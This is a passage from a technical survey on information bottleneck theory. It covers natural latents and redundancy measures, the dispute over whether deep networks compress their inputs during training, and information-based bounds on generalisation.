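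The translation guarantee covers the random latents on these curves only after we replace them with deterministic ones, which may have larger errors. The guarantee is also weak near the balanced point. The latent there carries only 0.90 bits about the observables, so three errors of 0.159 bits are not small by comparison.

### Redundancy as a bottleneck

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, constructs a bottleneck for several sources of information about one target. Pick a source S at random, observe its value, and compute a summary Q from the two. Q should predict Y well without revealing which source it came from. The redundancy bottleneck is therefore

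the maximum of I(Q;Y|S) over summaries with I(Q;S|Y) ≤ R,

where R is the number of bits Q may leak about the source. The result is a concave curve that never falls. At R = 0 it gives the Blackwell redundancy, the most information about Y in any variable that every source could produce by adding noise.

For example, let Y consist of three fair coin tosses. Two sources report the first and second tosses, and a third source reports the first and third. Q can contain only the first toss (1 bit) with no leakage, but it can contain both tosses its source reports (2 bits) with a leakage of 0.459 bits.

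The curve is useful when exact redundancy is too strict. In another of Kolchinsky's examples, four sources report a fair coin toss with error rates of 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The last source is pure noise, so the exact redundancy is zero. Allowing a leakage of 0.104 bits raises the average prediction to 0.335 bits, and separate curves for each source show that the first two are the most redundant. Such groups can be found this way without checking every subset of sources.

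But the method still needs a target, and it doesn't preserve the translation guarantee. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and Y is 1 only if both are 1. Each toss carries 0.311 bits about Y, all of which is redundant by Kolchinsky's measure because the tosses are related to Y in the same way. Someone who sees only X₁ learns nothing about X₂, and the natural latent between them is a constant.

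One way to remove the outside target is to let Y be the pair (X₁,X₂). Any variable that either observable alone could produce can then depend only on what both determine, so the exact redundancy equals C_GK. For two identical fair coins, this is 1 bit, but it drops to 0 if the coins have even a small chance of disagreeing. Kolchinsky proves that the redundancy bottleneck changes continuously for any R above zero, which avoids this sudden drop. At R = 0, any exact mediator determines the shared function, so the guarantee holds, though the latent is often empty. As R grows, Q can include details that only one observable contains, and the guarantee is lost.

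### Adding up information about every observable

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes keeping as much information as possible about every observable while limiting the latent's entropy. Let X stand for all n observables together and S now for the sum of I(Xᵢ;Λ). The post's claim is that, at a given entropy, the latent with the largest S has the smallest errors. For more than two observables, the mediation error is the total correlation TC(X|Λ) = ΣH(Xᵢ|Λ) − H(X|Λ), which measures all the dependence left among them. Expanding the definitions gives

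mediation error = TC(X) + I(X;Λ) − S and total redundancy error = nH(Λ) − S.

If Λ is a function of X, then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ). The claim is therefore correct among deterministic latents with the same entropy, where raising S lowers both errors equally.

The argument doesn't extend to random latents. The post states that any exact mediator with entropy k has the largest S possible for that entropy. For the coin and its 10% noisy copy, Wyner's hidden coin and a copy of X₁ are both exact mediators with an entropy of 1 bit, but S is 1.404 for the hidden coin and 1.531 for the copy of X₁. By the stochastic measure, the hidden coin is the better latent, with a total redundancy error of 0.342 bits compared with 0.469 for the copy of X₁. Holding I(X;Λ) constant instead of H(Λ) repairs the argument, since the total stochastic redundancy error is nI(X;Λ) − S.

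The entropy constraint causes another difficulty. The post requires H(Λ) ≤ k for mediation and H(Λ) ≥ k for redundancy, so the two halves of the proof meet only at exactly k. If the observables have finitely many values, there may be no deterministic latent with that entropy. A penalty avoids this. Counting the mediation error w times as heavily as the total redundancy error leads to minimising

H(Λ) − β S, with β = (w + 1)/(w + n).

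This is the deterministic bottleneck with the observables as targets. Chan, Lang and Jenner remarked that the deterministic bottleneck is "quite similar in motivation" to Wentworth's redundant information, and for deterministic latents the two match exactly in this sense.

β determines how many observables must share a piece of information for the latent to include it. Suppose the observables consist of independent coin tosses, some of which appear in several observables. Including a toss that appears in j observables adds 1 bit to H(Λ) and j bits to S, so it is worth including if β > 1/j. With ten observables and β = 0.3, the latent contains every toss that appears in at least four of them.

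Such a latent may be far from natural. A toss that appears in four of ten observables can't be recovered from the other six, so including it adds 6 bits of redundancy error. Leaving out a toss that appears in three adds 2 bits of mediation error. These errors limit how well the optimum can be translated, and choosing β does not make them small.

### What still has to be chosen

Treating observables alike does not remove every choice. Alice and Bob must also agree closely on how the observables are distributed, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that ordinary closeness is not enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice believes they are identical. Bob believes there is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that they are identical and that otherwise they are independent. Encoding Alice's strings with Bob's code would take at most 50 extra bits, yet her natural latent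 is the entire string, while a constant is an almost perfect natural latent for him.

They must also agree on what counts as an observable. Listing the same observable twice makes information found only in that observable look shared. Chan, Lang and Jenner give a less obvious example with two particles, which one can describe by their positions or by their centre of mass and the distance between them. If the positions are normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, they share 0.737 bits. Their average and difference are independent, so they share no information for a natural latent to capture. Physicists use both descriptions, and there is no accepted theory of which variables are right.

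## Do deep networks compress their inputs during training?

In ordinary classification, the label is the target, so a bottleneck curve exists even if nobody can compute it. We can therefore ask whether training moves a neural network towards that curve. It isn't obvious why it would, because the usual training loss measures how well the network predicts the label and doesn't include the rate, so any compression would be a side effect.

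Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that the layers of a good network should lie near the bottleneck curve, with deeper layers at smaller values of β. If we treat a whole layer as one summary T, it is a point on the information plane, a plot of relevance against rate. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so by the data processing inequality neither rate nor relevance can rise from one layer to the next. Tishby and Zaslavsky also suggested that the layers correspond to the critical values of β at which the best summary changes form, and that a network must compress its input to predict well on new data.

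The paper has no experiments, and the path it shows through the information plane is hypothetical. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best point. They also noted that getting closer to the curve requires randomness between the layers. An ordinary trained network has none, which is the source of most of the later dispute.

### The 2017 experiment

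Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the proposal on a problem small enough to enumerate every input. Each input assigns a binary digit to each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 possible patterns, all equally likely. The label depends only on properties that don't change when the sphere rotates. Patterns that can be rotated into one another belong to the same group, and the 64 groups mentioned earlier form a minimal sufficient statistic for rules of this kind. Identifying a pattern's group takes at most 6 bits, compared with 12 for the pattern itself.

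The labels are slightly random, with I(X;Y) ≈ 0.99 bits. But the input so nearly determines the label that the likelier label alone, a summary of at most 1 bit, keeps at least 0.95 bits of that information. The curve therefore has almost the same sharp corner as when the input fully determines the label.

The network's layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function. The hidden layers used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Each network had different random starting weights and a different sample of the patterns.

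To measure the rate and the relevance, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's output with the number of its bin. The list of bin numbers for a layer served as T. They could then calculate both quantities by running all 4,096 patterns through the network and counting.

In the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the relevance of the layers rose quickly. In the compression phase, which took up most of the training, the rate slowly fell. Compression began at around epoch 350, when the average gradient became small compared with its random variation between batches, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to this noise. The narrow layers near the output compressed first, and a first hidden layer of 12 units kept practically all the information about the input. When the networks trained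 on 85% of the patterns, relevance mostly continued to rise during compression. When they trained on only 5%, the compression phase also destroyed relevant information.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared the trained layers with the bottleneck curve. For each layer they took the predictions p(y|t), calculated the optimal encoder for those predictions at many values of β, and chose the β whose encoder was closest to the layer's own. The five layers in this comparison lay very close to the curve, and β fell with depth, as the 2015 proposal required. They concluded that deep networks in effect learn approximate minimal sufficient statistics.

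### Why the true rate doesn't move

The trouble is that these networks contain no bins. Their units pass on the full output of tanh, and the 30 intervals exist only in the analysis. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain what happens without them:

1. Once the weights are fixed, a given pattern always produces the same outputs. So H(T|X) = 0, and the rate equals H(T).
2. Because tanh is strictly increasing, it never sends two different sums to the same output. For almost any choice of weights, different patterns also give different sums.
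3. Every pattern therefore has its own output in every layer, which makes H(T) = 12 bits. The relevance is likewise stuck at I(X;Y), or 0.99 bits.

This is true of narrow layers as well. A single unit outputs a real number, and small differences in that number are enough to tell 4,096 patterns apart. If the input is continuous, the rate is infinite instead of 12 bits, but again it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. (Some activation functions can lose information about a finite set of inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero, is one.)

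On a plot of the true values, all the layers of a tanh network would stay at the same point throughout training. That point is not a bottleneck solution for any β, because an optimal summary keeps no detail beyond the minimal sufficient statistic and these layers keep at least 6 bits of such detail. The finding that layers converge to the curve can therefore hold only for their binned outputs.

Smaller bins bring the measured rate closer to the true one. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same kind of network with several bin sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves flattened out at 12 bits, so the fall in the rate depends on the size of the bins.

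### How bins produce two phases

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) shows how binning can make the rate rise and then fall. Its simplest model has one hidden unit that computes tanh(wX), where w is a weight and X has a standard normal distribution. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the measured information is as follows.

| Weight w | Information about X after binning (bits) |
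|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

When w is small, all the outputs are near zero and fall into a few central bins. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. When w is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two end bins, so T records little more than the sign of X. The true information is infinite in every row.

Weights usually start small and grow during training. In a tanh network they have to grow, because tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function. The measured rate would therefore tend to rise and then fall even if the network had no tendency to discard irrelevant detail.

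With ReLU in place of tanh, half of the inputs give an output of zero, and the outputs for the other half spread further apart as w grows. If the bins have a fixed width, the rate never falls as w grows, and each doubling of a large w adds about half a bit to it.

Saxe and colleagues found the same contrast in full networks. They reproduced the 2017 result with the original code, then changed the activation function to ReLU and divided the range of outputs seen during training into 100 bins. The rate of the ReLU layers rose throughout training. On handwritten digits, a larger tanh network compressed, but its ReLU counterpart compressed only in the final layer, which used an S-shaped function. For the digits they added imaginary noise to the outputs instead of binning them, so the contrast doesn't depend on binning. A gentler S-shaped function gave modest compression, and a smoothed version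 of ReLU gave none.

They also computed each update from the whole training set, which removes the random variation between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before and the ReLU networks still didn't, so the measured compression does not require noisy gradients.

The choice of bins mattered as much as the choice of activation function. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum, before tanh was applied, most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers compressed, near the very end of training, when their outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

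Imaginary noise has a similar weakness, because the measured rate can change even when the function the network computes does not. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input X by w₁ and then by w₂, and the analysis adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden value. If X is standard normal and w₁ = 10, the hidden layer's measured rate is 3.3 bits. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 lowers the measured rate to 0.5 bits but leaves the network's output the same for every input.

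One experiment in the same paper is more favourable to the original idea. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 helped to predict the target and 70 were irrelevant. The total rate rose during training, but the information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. It fell while the network was fitting the target, not in a separate phase. Minimal sufficiency concerns this irrelevant information, and the total rate can rise even as a layer loses it, because the layer may gain more useful information than it loses.

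### The public reply

An earlier version of the paper by Saxe and colleagues appeared in 2018, and the argument began during its review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" on the public review site. They wrote that their critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase in their ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later used their own estimator and reported both phases in a ReLU network.

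Drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed compression, six that didn't, and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi's study of ensembles of infinitely wide networks is among the six that found no compression.

A more accurate estimator could not have settled this dispute, because the true rate for a tanh network with a finite set of inputs is already known and is constant. Both sides measured the rate after reducing precision, but they reduced it differently. Saxe and colleagues make this point when they distinguish the assumption of bins or noise from the method of estimation.

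### Networks with real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues made the rate meaningful by adding a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during training and afterwards. The next layer receives the noisy value, so small differences between outputs are lost, and the rate is finite and depends on the weights. The noise need not reduce accuracy much. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network made about 50 errors on the validation set, and one with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the network made about 2,200.

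In such a network, compression is the clustering of inputs that share a label, as a small example shows. A single tanh unit has four possible inputs. Three of them, −3, −1 and 1, have one label, and the input 3 has the other. At first the weight is zero, so all four outputs coincide and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs separate. If the noise is small enough to leave all four distinguishable, the rate is 2 bits. Later the three outputs with the same label crowd together near −1 until the noise hides the differences between them. Once they have merged completely, the rate is only 0.81 bits.

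The same thing happened in the 2017 network with noise of standard deviation 0.005. The rate of the three-unit layer rose until about epoch 28 and fell markedly from around epoch 80, as the outputs gathered into clusters. Further training pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible outputs. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented most units from reaching the flat ends of tanh, and the compression almost disappeared.

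These experiments support the original claim in that a real rate can fall during training. They also show, contrary to Saxe and colleagues, that activation functions that never level off can produce compression. A linear version of the network compressed by projecting its inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues constructed another example with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

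Clustering also explains the earlier results for networks without noise. As a layer's outputs cluster, they occupy fewer bins, so the entropy of the binned outputs falls even though the true rate stays at 12 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the 2017 experiment had recorded this clustering.

Merging two inputs in a bottleneck summary destroys the difference between them, but clustering them in a noiseless network may leave a tiny difference that a later layer could magnify and recover. In a noisy network, compression also depends on the amount of noise. When Goldfeld and colleagues used much more noise in the tanh network, the clusters still formed but there was very little compression, because the noise had blurred the inputs within each cluster from the start and left little information to lose.

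Bins also stop being informative in large layers. Ten units with 30 bins each have about 590 trillion possible combinations. In a network for handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit and still found that nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own combination, in every layer and throughout training. The distances between outputs were more informative. After only one epoch, the last two layers' outputs for images of the same digit were already clearly closer to one another than to those for other digits.

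### Adapting the bins to the network

The ReLU result also had a weakness, because Saxe and colleagues used one set of bins for all layers and epochs even though ReLU outputs have no upper limit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found that the largest output can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. With shared bins, a layer's outputs may be so small that they all fall into the lowest bin.

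They instead chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct output values. A second method scaled hypothetical noise to the largest output in the layer, and the two methods gave similar results. They trained 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average, which showed no distinct phases.

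Networks using other activation functions without two flat ends, such as ELU and Swish, did compress on average, though less than tanh networks. A penalty on large weights made the ReLU networks compress strongly later in training. Whether a network compresses by this measure therefore depends on its starting weights and the weight penalty as well as its activation function.

Adaptive bins remove the dependence on scale but hide some clustering. If a layer has a single unit that gives every input a different output, each bin holds the same number of values, so the binned entropy is always at its maximum, however tightly the outputs cluster. In wider layers, the measure can fall when the units become more alike or when outputs coincide exactly. It therefore measures something slightly different from the 2017 measure, rather than the same thing more accurately.

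### Exact measurements

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by making the networks discrete. They rounded each unit's output to one of 256 values (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer, including during training. Because the units transmit only these values, counting them gives the exact rate and relevance.

They trained the 2017 network on its original 4,096 patterns, 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. The quantised networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. The results below are averages over these runs.

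| Layer | With tanh in the hidden layers | With ReLU in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden | Fitting, briefly interrupted, then compression | Fitting, no compression |
| Earlier hidden | Almost constant | Fitting, little or no compression |

Lorenzen and colleagues describe this as fitting in all layers, but the earlier tanh layers showed very little of it because they kept nearly all the information from the start. In the last hidden ReLU layer, the rate even rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

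The compression phase was not purely an artefact of binning, since it occurs in the last hidden tanh layer even when mutual information is computed exactly. Saxe and colleagues were also right that hidden ReLU layers can learn the same task without it. Both networks compress in the output layer, where compression is least surprising. That layer has two units whose outputs must sum to one, so with 8-bit values it can hold at most 8 bits about the input, and it is trained to predict a label that carries about 1 bit.

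Precision still affects the result. At 32 bits, Lorenzen and colleagues found almost no loss of information between layers. At 4 bits, more layers were distinguishable and the plots resembled those from binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. Coarse bins may therefore hide differences that the network needs. With only 30 bins, the relevance of the ordinary ReLU network sometimes appeared to rise from one layer to the next, which is impossible under the data processing inequality.

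The precision is still a choice, but it is now a property of the network instead of the analysis. The measured rate is therefore correct for the quantised network, but it may not apply to a network that runs at higher precision.

Results on handwritten digits were more mixed. Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 2. It showed a clear fitting phase and small compression phases in some ReLU layers at around epoch 1,500, but its accuracy peaked at about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their layers kept so much information, even at 8 bits, that only the last was distinguishable from the rest. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to resolve the controversy but acknowledge that they couldn't, because whether compression occurred depended on the architecture. They also conclude that exact rates are of limited use for analysing more complex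 networks.

### Replacing the rate

If the rate of an accurate network hardly changes, one response is to measure something else. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace I(X;T) with a quantity based on the separate features of the input, such as its pixels. For N features it is

C = (1/2N) Σᵢ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is a variable built from the network's predictions and the true labels, with more weight on combinations that occur together more often than chance would suggest. If every prediction is correct, they take Q to be the label itself.

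C is low when the features give little information about Q unless all of them are known. For example, let the input be two independent fair coin tosses. If the label records whether the tosses differ, neither toss alone gives any information about it, so C = 0. If the label is a copy of the first toss, C = 0.5 bits. In both cases, a perfect classifier's output carries 1 bit about the input. A fall in C therefore means the predictions depend more on combinations of features, and the network need not have discarded any information about its input.

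Westphal and colleagues report that C fell during training with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the ordinary rate of the final layer fell only with tanh. They also found that C fell in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. Their main results still use binning, though they repeated them with another estimator. They rescaled the plotted values to run from 0 to 1, so the plots show the direction of change but not its size in bits.

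These results don't support the 2017 claim about hidden layers, because C doesn't involve the hidden layers. By the definition of Q, two networks with perfect accuracy on the same data have the same C, even if one keeps every detail of the input in its last hidden layer and the other keeps only the label. C may still be a useful description of how a network's predictions develop.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, study individual layers of large image classifiers instead. Each layer in these networks applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. They fit a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the layer's outputs. Their measure, recoverability, is the share of the variance in new patches that the decoder reproduces. It measures how well the input of one layer can be rebuilt, rather than how much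 information the layer keeps about the whole network's input.

The decoder can only use differences large enough to help a simple reconstruction, so a layer might encode its input without loss in tiny variations of its output and still have low recoverability. The measure also gives more weight to directions in which the patches vary a lot, whether or not those directions help predict the label. More flexible decoders recovered more from layers that are real bottlenecks, so the values for those layers are lower bounds on what someone could reconstruct.

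In seven of the nine classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last (counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel). Much of this drop is due to architecture. Recoverability was lower where the patches varied in many directions relative to the layer's number of output channels, and this ratio predicted recoverability more consistently across architectures than depth did.

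To measure the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones, leaving its input unchanged. Average recoverability was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 models. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet, an early image classifier, to +0.039 in ResNet18, a later classifier trained on small photographs. Training thus tends to make a layer's input harder to reconstruct, but the effect is usually small and sometimes goes the other way. They didn't track recoverability during training, so the results can't show whether it fell during fitting or in a later phase.

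## Does compression explain why deep networks generalise?

Whether a layer appears to compress depends on its activation function, its weights and the precision of the measurement. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that noise in the gradients causes compression, and that compression prevents overfitting and brings trained layers close to the bottleneck curve. A network generalises if its generalisation gap, which is its average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data, is small.

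### Why compression might help

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. The intuition is that a layer with a rate of R bits sorts its inputs into about 2ᴿ groups, and a learner needs examples from each group to learn its label. Each bit of compression would then halve the data needed.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, trace this idea to a conjecture that Shwartz-Ziv and others published in 2019. With n training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

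gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

For 3,500 examples and δ = 5%, reducing the rate from 12 bits to 6 would lower this limit from 0.77 to 0.10.

### Networks where the two come apart

Saxe and colleagues tested the link using linear networks, for which the generalisation error has an exact formula, as does the rate if one assumes some noise in the hidden layer. A "teacher" network computed a weighted sum of 100 inputs and added noise, and "student" networks learned from examples of its output. Saxe and colleagues compared the students with nonlinear networks trained on the 2017 task.

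| Network | Did the measured rate fall? | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 2017 task | Yes | Good |
| Tanh, trained on only 30% of the patterns | Yes | Some overfitting |
| ReLU, 2017 task | No | Good |
| Linear student | No | Good |
| Linear student, as many examples as inputs | No | Severe overfitting |

Networks can generalise well or badly whether or not the measured rate falls, so a fall is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Even if bins and imaginary noise measure the wrong thing, the true rate of a tanh network on a finite set of inputs never changes, so it can't explain why one such network generalises better than another.

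The narrower claim that discarding irrelevant information can help a network generalise is better supported. If some inputs are pure noise, a network has to ignore them to predict well. Suppose a linear model has 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, only 30 of which matter, and 200 training examples. Fitting all 100 weights by least squares adds an expected error about equal to the noise variance, while fitting only the 30 useful ones adds 0.18 times as much. The linear network with 70 irrelevant inputs lost information about them during fitting even as its total rate rose, so the total rate is a poor measure of how much irrelevant information a network discards. Spiridonov and colleagues also mention that Gabrié and colleagues found compression in ReLU networks when the task had irrelevant inputs.

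Binary networks, whose units have only two possible outputs, avoid the problem of infinite rates, but results on them still don't support the general claim that compression explains generalisation. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the relation between the two depends on the architecture and the dataset, and that in some cases the more compressed layers generalised worse.

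### Bounds on the generalisation gap

The 2019 conjecture treats the encoder as if it had been chosen without using the training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with a counterexample for encoders that learn from the data. Such a counterexample could use two equally common labels and a layer that outputs the correct label for each of 60,000 stored training images and 0 for every other image. The layer's rate on new images is almost zero, so the conjecture would limit the gap to about 0.006, but the network makes no errors on the training data and is wrong half the time on new data.

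Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a second term. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the gap is at most about

√[(superfluous information + the encoder's information about the training set) / n].

The superfluous information, I(X;T|Y), is the rate minus the relevance, and is also one of the redundancy errors for natural latents. A deterministic layer with b bits of superfluous information has about 2ᵇ typical outputs for each label. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so b appears in it directly rather than as a power of two. If the encoder contains c bits about the training set, training is likely to produce one of about 2ᶜ encoders, and the guarantee must cover all of them at once, which adds c. The layer that memorised 60,000 images has almost no superfluous information, but its encoder contains so much information about the training set that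 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The bound applies to every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value. Early layers keep more of the input, while the encoders for later layers contain more information about the training set. In an ordinary tanh network with finitely many inputs, however, every hidden layer keeps all the inputs distinct. The superfluous information is therefore the same throughout, and the main term is lowest at the input, before any learned processing. The output layer has a separate bound that doesn't involve compression. Kawaguchi and colleagues also prove a version for binned outputs, which keeps the bound finite when the true information is infinite. This version adds a penalty of twice the largest change in loss that binning can cause. Coarser bins lower the information but raise the penalty.

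They also tested how well these quantities predict the gap. In 216 small networks whose rate they held nearly constant, the superfluous information had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap, and adding the encoder term raised this only to 0.41. They then trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR10, varying the architecture, weight penalty, batch size and training sample. When they took the lowest value over the layers, superfluous information alone had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap, and the two terms together had 0.85. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the networks, were similar, at 0.70 and 0.86. But the rate averaged over the layers had almost as high a rank correlation without the encoder term, at 0.85. These results support a link between compression and generalisation, but the settings that changed the information may also have changed the gap in other ways. Kawaguchi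 and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to reduce the gap, but not a necessary one.

### Describing the outputs instead

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, object to any bound that relies on mutual information, because mutual information can be infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. It also ignores how the outputs are arranged. Randomly shuffling a layer's possible outputs leaves its rate and relevance unchanged, but may make a simple boundary between two classes very complicated. An older bound by Vera and colleagues has a further term that grows with the number of possible outputs, which makes the bound too large to be useful for realistic networks.

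An appendix to *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* argues that the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues really depends on two entropies, H(T|Y) and the entropy of the encoder's weights. For a layer with random outputs, H(T|Y) is the superfluous information plus H(T|X), so adding noise can lower the rate without improving the guarantee. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the extra H(T|X) term but point out that it is zero for a deterministic layer.

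Sefidgaran and colleagues instead measure how briefly one can describe a layer's outputs. They take the n training examples and n new ones, mix them so that nobody can tell which is which, and encode the outputs for all 2n with a code chosen in advance. If a short description covers both sets and the predictions fit the training labels, the predictions for new examples are probably good too. For K classes, the expected gap is at most

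2√[(2 × description length + K + 2) / n].

An arbitrary shuffling of the outputs would need a long description, because a code chosen in advance could not be tailored to it. Tightly clustered outputs need only a short one, because the theory also allows approximate descriptions. This answers the objections about structure and infinite rates, but the bound still requires a very short description. With ten classes and 60,000 training examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points requires a description length of at most 69 nats, or about 100 bits, for all 120,000 outputs.

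*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) offers another alternative, with bounds that depend on the largest possible loss, the information lost through irreversible operations, and a generalised entropy of the features given the label. Qi motivates the framework by claiming that only exponential families can be consistently estimated from finite samples. This claim goes well beyond the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem and is false. For example, the sample median consistently estimates the centre of a Cauchy distribution, and the Cauchy family is not exponential.

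### Does gradient noise cause compression?

The proposed mechanism for compression has three steps:

1. Once the training error is small, the average gradient is tiny compared with its variation between batches, so the weights wander almost at random.
2. This random walk spreads the weights as widely as the training error allows, which maximises their entropy.
3. Maximising the entropy of the weights also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given a layer, and so minimises the rate.

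Saxe and colleagues point out that the third step doesn't follow. The entropy of the weights describes how much they vary between training runs, while H(X|T) describes uncertainty about the input to one network with fixed weights. A typical result of a random walk isn't necessarily a network that discards information about its input.

The experiments are also evidence against gradient noise as the cause of compression, since tanh networks compressed about as much without it. Saxe and colleagues saw the change from large to small average gradients even in networks that never compressed, including linear ones.

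Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the same mechanism to explain why depth helps. In simple diffusion, the time needed to compress by ΔI grows like exp(ΔI/D), where D measures how fast the weights spread. With D = 1, compressing by 6 units in one layer would take about 400 units of time, while three layers that each compress by 2 would take about 22 in total. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still captured the relevant information poorly after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six captured all of it at the output within 400. But the diffusion phase began at around epoch 350, so most of that improvement probably happened before diffusion could contribute.

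### Clusters and delayed generalisation

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give a more recent explanation that doesn't need noise. They connect late compression with neural collapse and grokking. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer's outputs for training examples of the same class shrink towards a single point. In grokking, a network fits its training data but does badly on new data until its performance there suddenly improves much later.

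The within-class variance V connects them. It is the average squared distance between an output and the mean for its class. Sakamoto and Sato first divide all outputs by the length of the longest, so that V doesn't depend on their scale. For two classes, if each class mean lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary, the error rate on new data is at most V/(V + m²). This guarantees only 50% accuracy when V equals m², but 90% when V is a ninth of m².

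A small V also limits superfluous information. Suppose we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to each rescaled output. The divergence between the noisy output for one input and a normal distribution of the same width around its class mean is their squared distance divided by 2σ². Averaging over inputs gives

I(X;T|Y) ≤ V/(2σ²) nats.

As in earlier work, the noise exists only in the analysis, and the limit depends on its size, σ. With V = 0.01, the limit is 0.72 bits for σ = 0.1 but 72 bits for σ = 0.01. The mathematics therefore concerns clustering, and σ sets the scale at which that clustering is measured.

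Sakamoto and Sato next prove that V shrinks on the training set under ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their proof assumes a squared loss, a smooth activation function, layers that narrow in a particular way and suitable starting weights. The time sufficient to fit the data doesn't depend on the weight decay λ, while the time sufficient for the clusters to tighten grows like 1/λ. The theorem only gives times by which each process will have finished, so it allows a long delay between them but doesn't prove one. A further bound limits how much V can differ between training data and new data, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples per class.

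The test used a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units, trained on handwritten digits. Its starting weights were multiplied by eight, a known way to produce grokking. After 100,000 steps, the network classified all the training digits and 88% of new ones correctly. Stronger weight decay made V fall sooner, and the network also improved on new data and lost superfluous information sooner. Some estimates of superfluous information were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so only their downward trend is informative. A second measure of dependence showed the same trend.

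These experiments don't show that the clusters cause the improvement, because weight decay affects the whole network. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, changed the clustering more directly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with a loss term that rewarded spread-out classes. The clusters loosened throughout most of training, yet accuracy on training and new images was about the same as without the term. In a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, clustering began while the network was still memorising its examples, before it generalised.

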